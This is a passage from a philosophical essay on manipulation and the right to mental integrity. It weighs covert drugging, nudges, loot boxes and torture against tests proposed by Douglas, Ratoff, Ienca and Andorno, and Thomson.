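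In a simpler version from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), Beth finds a new desire to study, weighs her options, and skips a planned camping trip, which offends her friends. The article takes it as clear that Beth has been wronged, but treats whether her friends may blame her as a separate question. So someone can think that Ruth signs the contract freely and still think that Daniel wrongs her.

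In each of Derk Pereboom's four cases, Professor Plum kills a man named White for selfish reasons. According to a summary by the IEET, a technology think tank, neuroscientists in the first case press a button just before Plum starts to reason about what to do. This makes his reasoning so egoistic that he is certain to decide on murder, which he wouldn't have done otherwise. In the second, neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason egoistically much of the time. In the third, his family and community trained him to reason that way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. In all four he acts on desires he endorses and can respond to reasons. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible, so he isn't responsible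 in the fourth either.

Compatibilists have two main replies. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, "soft-liners" think Plum is responsible in some of the cases but not others, because in some he fails to meet a condition that compatibilists can reasonably require. Mele's condition about bypassing is one candidate. It works well for Beth, but less well for the second Plum, who had no earlier values or powers of self-control for the programmers to bypass. A similar puzzle arises about "instant agents", imaginary beings who come into existence fully formed. Mele has connected it with the question of how ordinary children first become responsible.

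"Hard-liners" such as Michael McKenna deny that Plum clearly lacks responsibility, even in the first case. McKenna suggests starting from the fourth case, where Plum is much like the rest of us, and working backwards. Frankfurt, also a hard-liner, held that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for the actions that result from it. This view is consistent, but it implies that more thorough manipulation strengthens the case for holding the victim responsible, much as the more thorough drug was harder to call coercive.

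### From a new character to an hour of trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls radical reprogramming "global manipulation", to distinguish it from the ordinary kind, and notes that few writers have explored how the two are related. Even if global manipulation takes away all of a person's freedom, a small influence may not take away any. The brainwashers left Beth with no competing values that might have led her to reject the new ones. Ruth keeps all her values, so when the drug wears off she can look at Daniel's figures again and regret trusting him. So part of what makes Beth's case so disturbing may be missing from Ruth's altogether.

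Small influences can still be decisive. The button in Pereboom's first case leaves most of Plum's mind unchanged, but without it he wouldn't have killed anyone. Suppose that ten people in Ruth's position are deciding whether to sell, and that six would sign without the drug and seven sign with it. If the drug puts nobody off signing, exactly one person signs because of it, although nobody may be able to tell who. The other nine do what they would have done anyway, so it would be misleading to say that each of the ten has lost a tenth of her freedom.

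So the free-will cases mainly help us identify what matters about an influence. It seems to matter whether the influence settled the decision, whether it left the person with values from which she could reject it, and whether she could have noticed it. We can't learn from these cases how seriously to take an influence that raises little concern on any of these points. We also shouldn't assume that an influence too weak to reduce someone's responsibility is too weak to wrong her.

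### Secret moral improvement

Interventions that make people morally better are a harder test, because many of us would like the result. In "Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine" (2012), Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds. It does not intervene in minor lying and cheating. But if someone is about to commit a murder, it alters his intention, and he believes he has changed his own mind.

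Savulescu and Persson argued that the God Machine takes no freedom from people who never intend the acts it prevents, since it never alters their minds. A would-be murderer does lose some freedom, but they thought this could be acceptable because freedom is only one value among others. They were more interested in a less drastic method, biomedical treatments that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They argued that someone who became kinder this way would be as free as someone who was kind by nature.

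The bioethicist John Harris had already objected that moral enhancement threatens the "freedom to fall", an idea he took from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He thought there was no virtue in doing what one can't help doing. This is true of the man whose intention the machine has altered, but his virtue seems to matter much less than his victim's life. Robert Sparrow's 2014 reply, "Better Living Through Chemistry?", raised the more serious problem that the people doing the enhancing would have power over the people they enhanced. This applies even to someone the machine never alters, because her thoughts remain her own only as long as whoever controls the machine keeps its threshold where it is.

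Parker Crutchfield went further in "Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert" (2019). He argued that if it is right to make moral enhancement compulsory, then it is a public health measure, and a secret programme would promote liberty, equality, autonomy and overall welfare better than an open one. Liberty is the clearest case, because an open programme would require the state to force or punish people who refused, and a secret one would not. During the coronavirus pandemic, Crutchfield suggested in an article for a general audience that drugs that made people more cooperative might be given secretly, perhaps in the water supply, because those who most needed them would be the least likely to volunteer.

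Secrecy weakens the comparison with public health. Many towns put fluoride in their water, but they do it publicly, so residents can read the evidence, buy bottled water or campaign to stop it. Nobody could do any of this about a secret programme. If the drug made people too trusting of their government, for example, they would struggle to notice, and the drug might also make them less inclined to ask. Secrecy may let people go on feeling that they run their own lives, but that isn't enough to preserve their autonomy, since Ruth feels the same while Daniel's drug is working.

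Crutchfield could answer that these are objections to compulsory enhancement in general, and that he only compares two ways of carrying it out. But only the open programme lets people discover mistakes and vote out those who made them. One can also turn his conditional around. If compulsory enhancement would work acceptably only in secret, that is a reason not to make it compulsory.

### Overruled openly or changed in secret

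Suppose a second machine stopped murders by openly paralysing the killer's arm and telling him why. He would still want to kill, and he would be furious. The God Machine would spare him this frustration by removing his intention. A hedonist who considers only the killer has to prefer the God Machine, and Crutchfield's argument appeals partly to the same thought.

The comparison looks different when the person hasn't done anything to forfeit control. Suppose a court puts Ruth's affairs in the hands of a guardian, who sells the house over her objections. This may humiliate her and distress her for years, but she knows that she didn't want to sell and who overruled her, and she can appeal. If Daniel instead uses his drug to make her sell, she is spared the distress but has nothing to appeal against, because as far as she knows the decision was hers. She may even defend it to her friends. If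 it turns out badly, she and her friends will blame her, just as Beth's friends blamed Beth for the camping trip.

These advantages of openness depend on the person being able to use them. Nurses sometimes have to choose between holding down a frightened patient with severe dementia to give an injection and hiding a tablet in his food. If he needs the medicine and can't understand any explanation, the hidden tablet is usually kinder. It doesn't take away any chance to object that he could have used, but his family and doctors should know about it so that someone can object for him. The method of overruling someone also matters. A competent adult might reasonably prefer a harmless drug in her coffee to a beating, even if the drug left her unaware that anyone had interfered.

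But for an adult like Ruth, being changed secretly seems worse when the outcome is the same and the open method is not brutal. The guardian takes the decision away from her but leaves her judgment alone. Daniel's drug alters the judgment she would need to object, and because he gives it secretly, she doesn't know there is anything to object to.

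## Which influences would a right over one's mind forbid?

Daniel's drug changes Ruth's mind without her consent, but an honest estimate for a new roof might do the same. She may not have agreed to hear the estimate, and it may alarm her and upset her plans. If she had a right against every change of mind she hadn't agreed to, Daniel could infringe it by persuading her with an argument.

Some definitions of the right are very broad. *The Right to Mental Integrity* (Cassinadri, 2025) quotes the philosopher Andrea Lavazza, who holds that nobody may alter a person's mental states without consent "in order to condition the individual in any way". That would forbid most advertising and a good deal of family life. According to the summary of Douglas's own project on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the most important objection to the right is that it seems to make mundane and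 widely accepted influences unacceptable.

Douglas and Forsberg suggest two limits on a right over the mind, which they take from the right over the body. The first is the size of the effect, since I don't infringe your right over your body if I wave my hand near your arm and the hairs quiver. The second is the means. I don't infringe that right if I tell you a story so disgusting that you retch, but I do if I make you retch by spiking your drink. They doubt that a persuasive argument infringes a right over the mind, even if its effect is large. But they leave open how large an effect has to be and which means count.

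### How large a change?

Douglas has since proposed several measures of an influence's size, which Cassinadri lists: how many mental states it alters, how central or important they are, how much they change, and how long the change lasts. The drug in Ruth's tea wears off within an hour, but it alters something important, her trust in her brother. Douglas thinks an attachment to a friend who died long ago can be important too, even if it barely affects the rest of someone's mental life.

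These measures can conflict, and there is no obvious way to combine them. One drug might make someone furious for a minute, while another might make her very slightly less fond of her home town for life. Cassinadri reports that Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel object that the threshold is unclear, or at least hard to apply. Ligthart answers that human rights law often uses open-ended terms, such as "private life", and courts work out their meaning case by case. This is a good answer for courts, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether what she is about to do would wrong another person.

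Ligthart also has three replies to the worry that, with a vague threshold, too many influences would count as infringements. The first is that human rights typically bind states, so they seldom apply to what private people do to one another. This doesn't help with a moral right, which, as he allows, everyday influences between citizens might still infringe. The second is that people implicitly consent to many everyday influences, for example by choosing to read the news or go to a crowded pub. This works well for the pub but, as he recognises, can't cover influences people don't know about. The third is that an influence that infringes a right may still be justified. This is less satisfying, because it suggests that Daniel needs an excuse for telling Ruth about the roof, and most people would say he doesn't.

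The size of the change can't be the only limit on the right. James's arguments destroyed Jacques's faith and led to his death, which is a far larger change than an hour of extra trust. If James infringed no right over Jacques's mind and Daniel infringes one over Ruth's, the difference must be in the means they used.

### Four tests

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) summarises the test that Douglas now defends. An action infringes the right if it significantly alters someone's mental states through a process that is insensitive to the reasons for and against that alteration. Ruth's reasons for trusting Daniel include his past honesty, and her reasons against include his interest in the sale. The drug raises her trust regardless of these reasons, so it would work just as well if he were a swindler. The roof estimate, however, would lose much of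 its effect if she learned that the builder owed Daniel a favour.

Asking what would have happened if the reasons had been different is only a rough guide to whether a process is sensitive to reasons. Douglas prefers to ask how much the reasons actually helped cause the result.

Another possible test is resistibility, or how easily the target could stop the influence from working. By this test, Daniel infringes Ruth's right because she can't stop a tasteless drug from working, whereas she can tell a nagging brother to go away.

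The bioethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a narrower test in 2017. As Ligthart quotes them, a threat to mental integrity must involve direct access to and manipulation of neural signalling, lack the person's informed consent, and result in physical or psychological harm. Drugs and implanted electrodes count as direct, while speech and pictures are indirect because they reach the brain through the senses. The usual argument that this difference matters is that a person can question what she sees or hears before it changes her, but can't do the same with a chemical.

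Ratoff (2024) argues in *The Right to Mental Autonomy* that we have a right to form attitudes in light of reasons. He says this right protects us against brain surgery or drugs without our consent, subliminal messages, and any advertising or nudging that doesn't give reasons. In his view, the only fully permissible ways to influence someone's thinking are those that seek to engage her rational faculties. In a passage that Ligthart quotes, Ratoff adds that the reasons must be "overt", meaning that they don't influence her by bypassing her awareness.

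Ratoff's test is close to the one Douglas defends, but the two can give different results. Suppose a lecturer presents a sound argument and one listener accepts it only because he likes her voice. Her method is meant to engage his reason, so Ratoff can call it permissible. But the process that changed his mind was insensitive to the reasons for the conclusion, so on Douglas's test she may have accidentally interfered with his mind.

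### A lion, some lights, frying onions and perfume

In his paper on trespassing on the body, Douglas tested reasons-insensitivity and resistibility on cases in which one person changes another's body by psychological means. The difficulties that arise in those cases also arise for the mind.

In Lion on the Loose, Ingrid truthfully tells Jarvis that there is a lion in the neighbourhood. She wants his stress hormones to rise so that he will be ready to run, and they do. Douglas doubts that she has trespassed on Jarvis's body, though releasing a gas with the same effect would have been a trespass. The reasons test fits this judgment. The lion gives Jarvis a reason to be alert, and he would probably have reacted less if he had known that Ingrid was a prankster or that the lion was a tame cub. A resistibility test would wrongly count the warning as a trespass, because once Jarvis believes Ingrid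 he can hardly stop his hormones from rising.

Testing whether an influence can be resisted works no better for the mind. Someone who follows a short, valid proof may be unable to doubt its conclusion. It would be strange if a teacher infringed her students' rights by explaining the proof clearly but not by explaining it badly. A defender of the test could count only influences that are hard to resist for some reason other than their merit, but she would then be using the reasons test.

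In two cases, someone influences a sleeping person who doesn't notice. In Flashing Lights, Lex is asleep in Kira's spare room. From outside the room, Kira flashes coloured lights at him at a particular frequency. He sees them subconsciously through his closed eyelids, and they cause a small seizure in the part of his brain that controls his left foot, which twitches for several minutes. In Cooking Sounds, Mana plays the sound of frying onions to make Nola salivate more in her sleep.

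Douglas's narrow account of bodily trespass requires touching or non-psychological means, so it excludes both cases, because even subconscious perception is a psychological process. But if Kira had used magnets to make Lex's foot twitch, that would clearly have been a trespass, and Douglas finds it arbitrary to treat the lights differently. Both broader tests treat the two methods alike, since the twitching doesn't depend on any reason Lex has to move his foot, and he can't prevent it.

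Flashing Lights is the more persuasive of the two cases because it involves a seizure. If Mana had only been cooking his dinner, Nola would have salivated just as much, and nobody would say he had trespassed on her body. Either his intention matters, which Douglas leaves open, or extra saliva is too slight an effect to count as a trespass.

In Perfume, Octavia wears perfume on a date to make Pim feel attracted to her, and it works, partly by raising his dopamine levels. Douglas stipulates that the scent doesn't make her smell more pleasant or show her good taste, and that no other reason Pim has to like her contributes to its effect. The reasons test then implies that she trespasses on his body, which many people would find absurd.

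The stipulations make this verdict less absurd than it sounds. A scent that attracts Pim without being pleasant is more like an inhaled drug than ordinary perfume. A defender of the test can accept the verdict about this strange scent and say that ordinary perfume gives people a modest reason to enjoy the wearer's company. She can also argue that the size of the effect matters. Cassinadri holds that a perfume with slight emotional effects is too trivial to infringe anyone's rights, but that a chemist would infringe them if his perfume made everyone fall in love with him.

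### The choice Douglas leaves open

Douglas concludes that we face a dilemma. If we keep the narrow account, we can't explain what Kira and Mana do wrong. If we broaden it, we may have to say that Octavia trespasses on Pim's body or that Ingrid trespasses on Jarvis's. He doesn't choose between them, but he points out that the answer matters for regulation. Supermarkets use bakery smells, and restaurants use warm colours, to stimulate appetite hormones. If these are trespasses on the body, we have a strong reason to regulate them, because the law already takes bodily trespass very seriously.

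Douglas has now chosen the broader option for the mind. In *New Book*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute post about the book, he writes that subliminal imagery and loot boxes "likely fall within this scope". A loot box is a container in a computer game that holds a random reward. Random rewards sustain a player's dopamine response longer than predictable ones do, which strengthens the desire to keep playing. This is a problem on Douglas's test because the desire may grow just as strong in a player who has an exam in the morning as in one with nothing else to do.

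"Likely" seems the right word. Players choose the game and can see the boxes, and some enjoy the suspense, which is a good reason to open another. They may have consented, or the process may respond to reasons after all. But a player can know that the contents are random without knowing what random rewards will do to her desires. Her consent to the randomness doesn't obviously extend to those effects, and a child's consent counts for even less.

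### Does the influence have to be direct and harmful?

Ienca and Andorno avoid these problems because their test doesn't cover influence through the senses, and Ingrid, Kira, Mana and Octavia all work that way. But the test also doesn't cover hypnotising someone against her will, which seems a clear case of mental interference.

Directness is also a poor guide to what people can control. Cassinadri takes an example from Zohny and colleagues in which a device records information from one brain and delivers it to another by stimulation. The stimulation is direct, but the receiver could still think about the information and reject it, just as if she had heard it. A subliminal image gives her no chance to do that, even though it is indirect. Ienca and Andorno could answer that a legal test has to be easy to apply and that such devices are rare. That supports using directness as a rule of thumb,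 but it would still be reasonable to make exceptions for hypnosis and subliminal images.

Ligthart argues that the condition about harm is both too broad and too narrow unless someone specifies what harm is. If harm includes every painful state of mind, the condition doesn't narrow the right much, since we constantly upset one another in ways nobody has a right to prevent. If harm means something more serious, such as an injury to mental health, the condition permits secretly applying small currents to people's brains to make them happier, as you did to Lucien. One could reply that an unwanted change of mood is itself a harm, but as the neutral drug example showed, this is true only on some theories of well-being.

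Ligthart would therefore use directness and harm to decide whether an infringement is justified, not to define the right. Cassinadri instead keeps the condition about harm and replaces directness with a requirement that the influence bypass reasoning. He assigns significant but harmless influences of this kind to a separate right to cognitive liberty, which protects control over one's own mind. He can say that you infringed Lucien's cognitive liberty but left his mental integrity intact. The disagreement is partly about names, because someone who recognises both rights can condemn the current as firmly as Ligthart does, although she may think it less serious than an influence that also does harm.

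### Must we always offer reasons?

If Ratoff is right, many ordinary kindnesses are less than fully permissible. A nurse who speaks softly to calm a frightened patient changes how the patient feels without offering a reason to feel that way, and so does a host who lights candles to put his guests at ease.

Ratoff could exclude calm, which is a mood, by limiting the right to attitudes such as beliefs and intentions, but that would also exclude Lucien's gloom. An antidepressant slipped into someone's coffee would then infringe the right only if it went on to change their beliefs or intentions. Ratoff could instead say that the patient and the guests would consent if asked. They probably would, but people would also consent to many secret favours, and it is risky to let the person doing the favour decide which ones.

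Requiring reasons to be overt raises a further problem. An experienced driver may slow down before a bend because of signs she couldn't name, and so respond to good reasons without being aware of them. Suppose road engineers paint lines that make drivers slow down more at dangerous bends than at safe ones. The lines' effect tracks the driver's reasons for slowing down, so Douglas's test may allow them. Ratoff's seems to forbid them if they work outside her awareness. Defenders of nudges would say that his test should allow them.

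### If nudges respect reason, so do some drugs

Critics often say that nudges fail to treat people as rational agents. The philosophers Andreas Schmidt and Neil Levy have defended nudges against this charge. Douglas (2022), in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, argues that their defences have an unwanted implication, which is that nonconsensual neurointerventions can also treat people as rational agents.

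He compares two policies in a prison cafeteria. In Salience Nudge, the staff place the healthiest foods at eye level, because people tend to choose what they notice. In Thirst Drug, the room is so cool that prisoners drink too little, so the staff spray the air with a hormone that the body produces when short of water. In both cases the prisoners know about the policy and the reasons for it, but they have nowhere else to eat. Some take healthier food because of the nudge, and some take a cup of water because of the spray. Most people would find the spray much harder to accept.

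Schmidt holds that a way of making decisions is rational in a given environment if it reliably helps a person achieve her ends there, given her psychology. Choosing whatever catches the eye can be rational in this sense, and putting healthy food at eye level makes it work better for a prisoner who wants to live to see his grandchildren. But drinking when thirsty also serves people's ends, and the spray makes that work better in a cool room. So if the nudge neither exploits irrationality nor makes anyone less rational, the same is true of the spray.

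Schmidt might try to explain the difference by pointing out that the staff give no reasons when they release the spray. They would give one if they told the prisoners that spinach contains a lot of vitamins, but it isn't obvious that they give one by moving the spinach to a higher shelf.

Levy's *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms designed to respond to them. People tend to treat a prominent option as a recommended one, and following recommendations is often sensible. Douglas answers that someone can perceive a recommendation without recognising it as one. For example, if a woman always assumes that somebody dropped the receipt she finds on the pavement to recommend the shop, she is only lucky when she is right. Likewise, people drawn to food at eye level seem to respond to its position, regardless of why someone put it there.

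As evidence, Douglas cites a study by Floor Kroese and colleagues, who moved healthy food to a more prominent place at a train station. The change was equally effective whether or not they told customers the reason for it, and only 3 of 91 participants correctly identified the nudge. This counts against Levy, but not decisively, because customers may already assume, without thinking about it, that shops display what they recommend. If so, they would learn little from a sign explaining the display.

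Levy could say instead that a nudge gives someone a reason if its effect depends on whether she has that reason. For example, healthy food at eye level might attract people more strongly when their blood sugar is high. Douglas knows of no evidence that nudges typically work like this, but he thinks this is the most promising defence. However, it also covers some drugs. If the spray made prisoners thirstier the more dehydrated they were, its effect would closely follow their reasons to drink, so by the same standard the staff would give them a reason by spraying it.

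Douglas's argument follows the same pattern. He argues that if nudges are innocent simply because they replace one influence on a choice with another of the same kind, then at least one seemingly wrongful drug is innocent for the same reason.

Opponents can reply that the spray, unlike the spinach display, enters the prisoners' bodies. This is a real difference, and Douglas allows that the spray may infringe a right over the body. But opponents who rely on this difference give up the claim that drugs are special because using them fails to treat people as rational.

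Another reply is that treating people as rational means recognising their authority over their own thinking, and we can fail to do that even while improving their choices. This seems right to me only when the prisoners object, because an informed prisoner who welcomes the spray has exercised that authority.

 It also counts against nudging prisoners who object, so a defender of nudges can't use it to condemn only the drug.

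Defenders of nudges can also accept the conclusion. The prisoners know why they are thirsty, and each can consider whether he wants a drink. The spray makes them thirsty without their deliberation, but nobody deliberates about whether to be thirsty. Daniel's drug is harder to excuse this way, because Ruth would want to think about whom to trust.

Douglas also faces a difficulty with the version of the spray in which dehydration helps determine how thirsty each prisoner becomes. Dehydration is a reason to be thirsty, so the process seems sensitive to the reasons bearing on the change, and by his own test the staff may not have interfered with anyone's mind. He could require the sensitivity to work through what the person perceives or believes, as it does when Jarvis hears about the lion. Or he could say that the staff trespassed only on the prisoners' bodies.

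### Seven influences compared

The table applies the four tests to seven influences, assuming that the target hasn't consented and the effect is large enough to matter. The drug is the one in Ruth's tea, in the version where she loses nothing from the sale, and the warning is Ingrid's. The hypnotist gives an unwilling subject a new craving.

| Influence | Insensitive to reasons (Douglas) | Hard to resist | Direct, unconsented and harmful (Ienca and Andorno) | Not in light of reasons (Ratoff) |
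|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden only if the change itself is a harm | Forbidden |
| Hypnosis | Forbidden | Forbidden if she can't shake it off | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Subliminal image | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Loot box | Probably forbidden | Depends on the player | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Shelf placement | Depends on whether its effect follows reasons | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden unless it gives a reason |
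| Frightening true warning | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Argument | Allowed | Allowed unless she can't help believing it | Allowed | Allowed |

Douglas names drugs, subliminal imagery and loot boxes, and Ratoff names drugs, subliminal messages and nudges that give no reasons. The other entries come from applying the tests and are open to dispute.

The four tests give the same answers at the two extremes, forbidding a secret drug that does harm and allowing an argument that the listener can think over and reject. The true warning about lions fails only the resistibility test, which is a better reason to doubt that test than to forbid such warnings.

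Only Ienca and Andorno's test would permit hypnosis and subliminal images, and only because they aren't direct. Directness is at best a rough sign of how much control a person has, so the case for forbidding both is fairly strong. Real subliminal images may still be too weak to count as significant.

The answers about loot boxes and shelves depend much more on the theory, and on facts that philosophers can't supply, such as how much a player's desire to play responds to her reasons for stopping. A shelf may also affect someone too little to matter, since it could change what she has for lunch without changing anything she cares about.

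Covertness makes little difference to these answers. The friends who planted the calorie articles hid their purpose, but their influence passes all four tests because the reader weighed accurate facts and was free to ignore them. If they wronged him, they did so in some other way, perhaps by deceiving him about why he was seeing the articles.

Lies are harder to classify. Suppose Ingrid invents the lion. Jarvis reacts through the same process as before, and he would still react less if he knew she was a prankster, which suggests that the process is sensitive to reasons. But there is no lion to give him a reason, and Douglas prefers to ask which reasons actually helped cause the result. The answer depends on whether a false report from someone Jarvis has no cause to distrust is itself a reason to be afraid. If it is, Ingrid has wronged him by lying but hasn't interfered with his mind in Douglas's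 sense.

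## How does painless control compare in weight with pain?

If Daniel infringes Ruth's right over her own mind by drugging her tea, the infringement may still be minor. It isn't obvious whether that would be worse than giving her a toothache for ten minutes, or less bad.

Someone who calls the two comparable could mean that they reduce Ruth's well-being by the same amount. Or she could mean that Ruth's rights against them are equally stringent, so that it would take the same amount of good to justify infringing either. Or she could mean only that we can trade one off against the other, so that enough toothaches would outweigh the drug.

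Two things can be comparable in one of these senses and not in another. In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) remarks that she would rather break a finger than lose her job. Yet a rival who takes her job by doing it better infringes no right of hers, while someone who breaks her finger does. Thomson also thinks that nobody may kill one person to save billions of others from a minor headache, even though each headache is bad.

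### How bad is it for the victim?

Suppose you can save four lives by kicking a man in the shin. You would infringe his right not to be kicked but cause only brief pain and a bruise, so Thomson thinks you may kick him. But a surgeon may not cut up a healthy young man to give his organs to five patients, even though this would also save four lives on balance. Thomson explains the difference with her Aggravation Principle, which holds that the worse you make things for someone by infringing their right, the more stringent the right is. If another man had a disease that made any kick in the shin fatal, his right not to be kicked would be at least as stringent as his right not to be killed.

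This scheme easily accounts for the toothache. Thomson holds that causing someone pain infringes a right even if you don't touch or injure them, and her principle makes that right more stringent when the pain is worse or lasts longer. She doubts that you may give one person ten years of nausea even to save another's life.

Harmless infringements fit less well with the view that a right's stringency depends only on how much worse off the victim is. In one of Thomson's examples, she walks round a table and kisses a young man on the back of the neck, which infringes his right but does him no harm. On this view, his right would have the lowest possible stringency. So would the right of the unconscious woman in Gardner and Shute's example, who never learns that a man raped her. But her right is surely more stringent than his.

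Thomson can avoid this problem because she thinks something can be bad for you even if you never find out about it. She can say that the rape is terrible for the woman, and that even the neutral drug is slightly bad for Ruth. But she deliberately leaves it to intuition to determine what is bad for a person. So we can't use her principle, or the counterfactual account of harm, to settle how much the neutral drug matters until we have decided how bad it is for Ruth to be steered.

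Another of Thomson's examples suggests that the principle may be incomplete. A judge calls a lawyer, Alfred, to the bench and pinches his nose because she finds him lovely. Thomson thinks that his right against this is very stringent, given the judge's position, his own and the setting, and that it would be just as stringent if he had steeled himself and felt no insult. The pinch presumably hardly hurts. So either being treated this way is bad for Alfred whether or not he minds, or the stringency of his right depends on something besides how badly off he ends up. Someone who thinks harmless steering matters could say either about Ruth.

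Thomson disregards Alfred's feeling of insult because it is "belief-mediated", meaning he feels it only because of something he believes. Grief and humiliation are also belief-mediated, but pain and nausea aren't. People can feel belief-mediated distress irrationally, or steel themselves against it, and she thinks a tougher victim shouldn't have a weaker right. So on her view, Ruth's right against being drugged is equally stringent whether she never finds out or finds out and is miserable for a month. This helps the case for taking undetected influence seriously. But Daniel still makes things worse for Ruth by causing her a month of misery, and if he could foresee it, he had a further reason not to drug her tea.

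### Ten minutes of toothache

Suppose a toothache lowers Ruth's well-being by one point a minute for ten minutes. Suppose also that someone uses an undetectable drug to steer one of her choices, and that her life is just as pleasant as it would have been otherwise. For a hedonist, the drug does her no harm, so the toothache is worse whatever the choice was. Someone who thinks self-direction is good in itself can say that the harm depends on the choice. They might put it at a tenth of a point for the soup she orders at lunch, 5 points for her vote in a national election, and 500 for whom she marries. These figures are invented to show what the different views imply.

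Each of these drugs wears off within an hour, but the steering could go on for fifty years. If Ruth votes in twelve elections in that time, she loses 60 points from having all her votes steered. If her lunch is steered every day, she loses 50 × 365 × 0.1 points, or about 1,825. The table shows whether the steering or the toothache is worse on each of four views.

| What someone steers | Cost | Only feelings count | Every loss adds up | Losses under 1 point don't count | Steering always outranks pain |
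|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lunch | 0.1 | Toothache | Toothache | Toothache | Steering |
| One vote | 5 | Toothache | Toothache | Toothache | Steering |
| One marriage | 500 | Toothache | Steering | Steering | Steering |
| Twelve votes | 60 | Toothache | Steering | Steering | Steering |
| Fifty years of lunches | 1,825 | Toothache | Steering | Toothache | Steering |

Hardly anyone believes that covert steering is always worse than pain, since that would mean Ruth is better off having the toothache than having somebody secretly choose her soup. Adding up every loss is more reasonable, but it makes a lifetime of secretly chosen soups more than three times as bad as being tricked into marrying once, and most people would rather have the soups chosen for them.

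We could avoid this result by ignoring very small losses, much as Douglas allows that trivial interferences may infringe no right. But then someone could secretly decide every small thing Ruth does, including what she eats and wears, and we would count no loss at all. It seems better to judge the arrangement as a whole. Even though no single lunch matters much, fifty years of it would be an important fact about her life.

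The 5 points for a vote cover only Ruth's own loss. If someone drugged enough voters to change who governs, most of the damage might fall on people he hadn't drugged.

If we add up losses, preventing other people's toothaches could also justify drugging Ruth into marriage. Suppose a matchmaker could somehow spare 51 strangers a toothache this way. He would prevent a loss of 510 points by causing a loss of 500, so he could go ahead. Thomson would disagree. On her "High-Threshold Thesis", you may infringe a right only if at least one person's gain would be enough to justify it by itself. Sparing one stranger a toothache wouldn't justify drugging Ruth, so sparing a billion strangers wouldn't either.

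Thomson admits that this thesis is very strong and that some people are nervous about it when large numbers are involved. She doesn't rely on it elsewhere in her argument. The thesis doesn't make every right absolute, so the matchmaker might still be allowed to drug Ruth if that were the only way to save someone's life.

### An hour of warmth and a marriage

The 500 points depend on the assumption that the matchmaker altered Ruth's choice of husband. Suppose instead that his drug only made her feel warmly towards a suitor for an hour, during which the suitor proposed and she accepted. In that case, the matchmaker directly altered a passing feeling, which led to the marriage.

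Douglas thinks that how serious the wrong is depends partly on how important the altered mental state was, just as a breach of privacy is worse when the information is more sensitive. One of his examples of an important state is a person's belief that the scientific method is reliable. Thomson similarly says that a broken finger is a more serious harm to a violinist than to a mathematician because of the part the finger plays in the violinist's life, leaving aside how upset he is.

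If an hour of warmth is worth 2 points, the matchmaker's drug is less bad than the toothache. If we also count the marriage, it is fifty times as bad. So the ranking depends on whether we count knock-on effects, a question Douglas left open in his model trains example.

When we weigh a manipulation, we should count at least the later effects that the manipulator was aiming at, and probably those he could easily have foreseen. Counting all later effects seems too much. A barista who cheers up a customer with a drug might cause him to take a walk and meet his future wife, but she hasn't done anything as grave as arranging his marriage. Counting none of them would understate what the matchmaker did, since he chose the hour of warmth to bring about the wedding.

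Thomson would go further. She thinks that if you have a right against a result, you have an equally stringent right against whatever would bring it about, even by accident. In her example, a man flips his light switch and, through a freak series of coincidences, badly burns his neighbour. He isn't at fault, but he infringes his neighbour's right. If Ruth has a right against being manoeuvred into marriage, she therefore has an equally stringent right against the hour of warmth. But Thomson measures how badly off the victim is, while Douglas measures how much of the victim's mind someone has changed. A large change can be harmless, so the model trains would add nothing on Thomson's account if the new hobby isn't bad for the person who takes it up.

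### Sussman on torture

David Sussman's "What's Wrong with Torture?" (2005) casts doubt on weighing pain and control separately, as this section has done so far. Sussman argues that torture has a distinctive evil besides the pain and the use of someone as a means, because the torturer turns the victim's own agency against him. *Maureen Ramsay on torture*, a blog post about the political theorist's work, summarises this as forcing the victim to collude against himself. The pain and the desperate wish for it to stop are the victim's own, but both serve the torturer. Though helpless, the victim feels that he is taking part in his own betrayal.

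This differs from Daniel's blackmail, where Ruth compares her options and decides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture*, torture proper begins where such coercion has failed or has not been tried, and it aims to overwhelm the victim's rational control over his decisions.

We can test Sussman's idea with four versions of Ruth's story. In the first, which involves only pain, a malicious stranger uses a device to make her tooth ache for ten minutes and wants nothing from her. In the second, which involves only control, Daniel uses his drug and she signs. In the third, which involves both, Daniel uses the device and tells her he will stop when she signs. In the fourth, which involves neither, he shows her the roof estimate and she decides to sell.

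If the wrongs of pain and control simply added up, the third version would be as bad as the first two together. Suppose that the stranger hurts Ruth's tooth in the morning and Daniel drugs her in the afternoon. She suffers the same pain and signs the same contract as when Daniel uses the device. But many people would find Daniel's use of the device worse, because he gets her signature through her wish for relief. That judgment gives Sussman's view some support.

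The comparison isn't conclusive, because Ruth is also more frightened and humiliated when Daniel uses the device, so the difference might just be that she suffers more. We can't remove those feelings without also removing much of the experience that Sussman describes. The device is also less bad than the drug in one respect, since Ruth knows what Daniel did and can contest the sale.

The toothache is also too mild to be a full test. Ruth can probably still think while her tooth aches, so Daniel's use of the device is close to ordinary coercion. The Encyclopedia notes that a torture victim, by contrast, can think of little except the suffering and the torturer. Even a kidney stone, which nobody inflicts, can leave a person unable to consider anything else. A version with only pain is therefore hard to construct when the pain is severe, because such pain destroys self-control whether or not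 anyone intends it to.

*Psychological torture (2022)* describes a related difficulty in practice. Survivors, researchers and therapists see mind and body as a unity, so it is a mistake to classify methods or their effects as purely physical or purely psychological. But one definition it lists includes an extreme form of control without pain, since it covers methods meant to obliterate a victim's personality even if they cause no pain or anguish.

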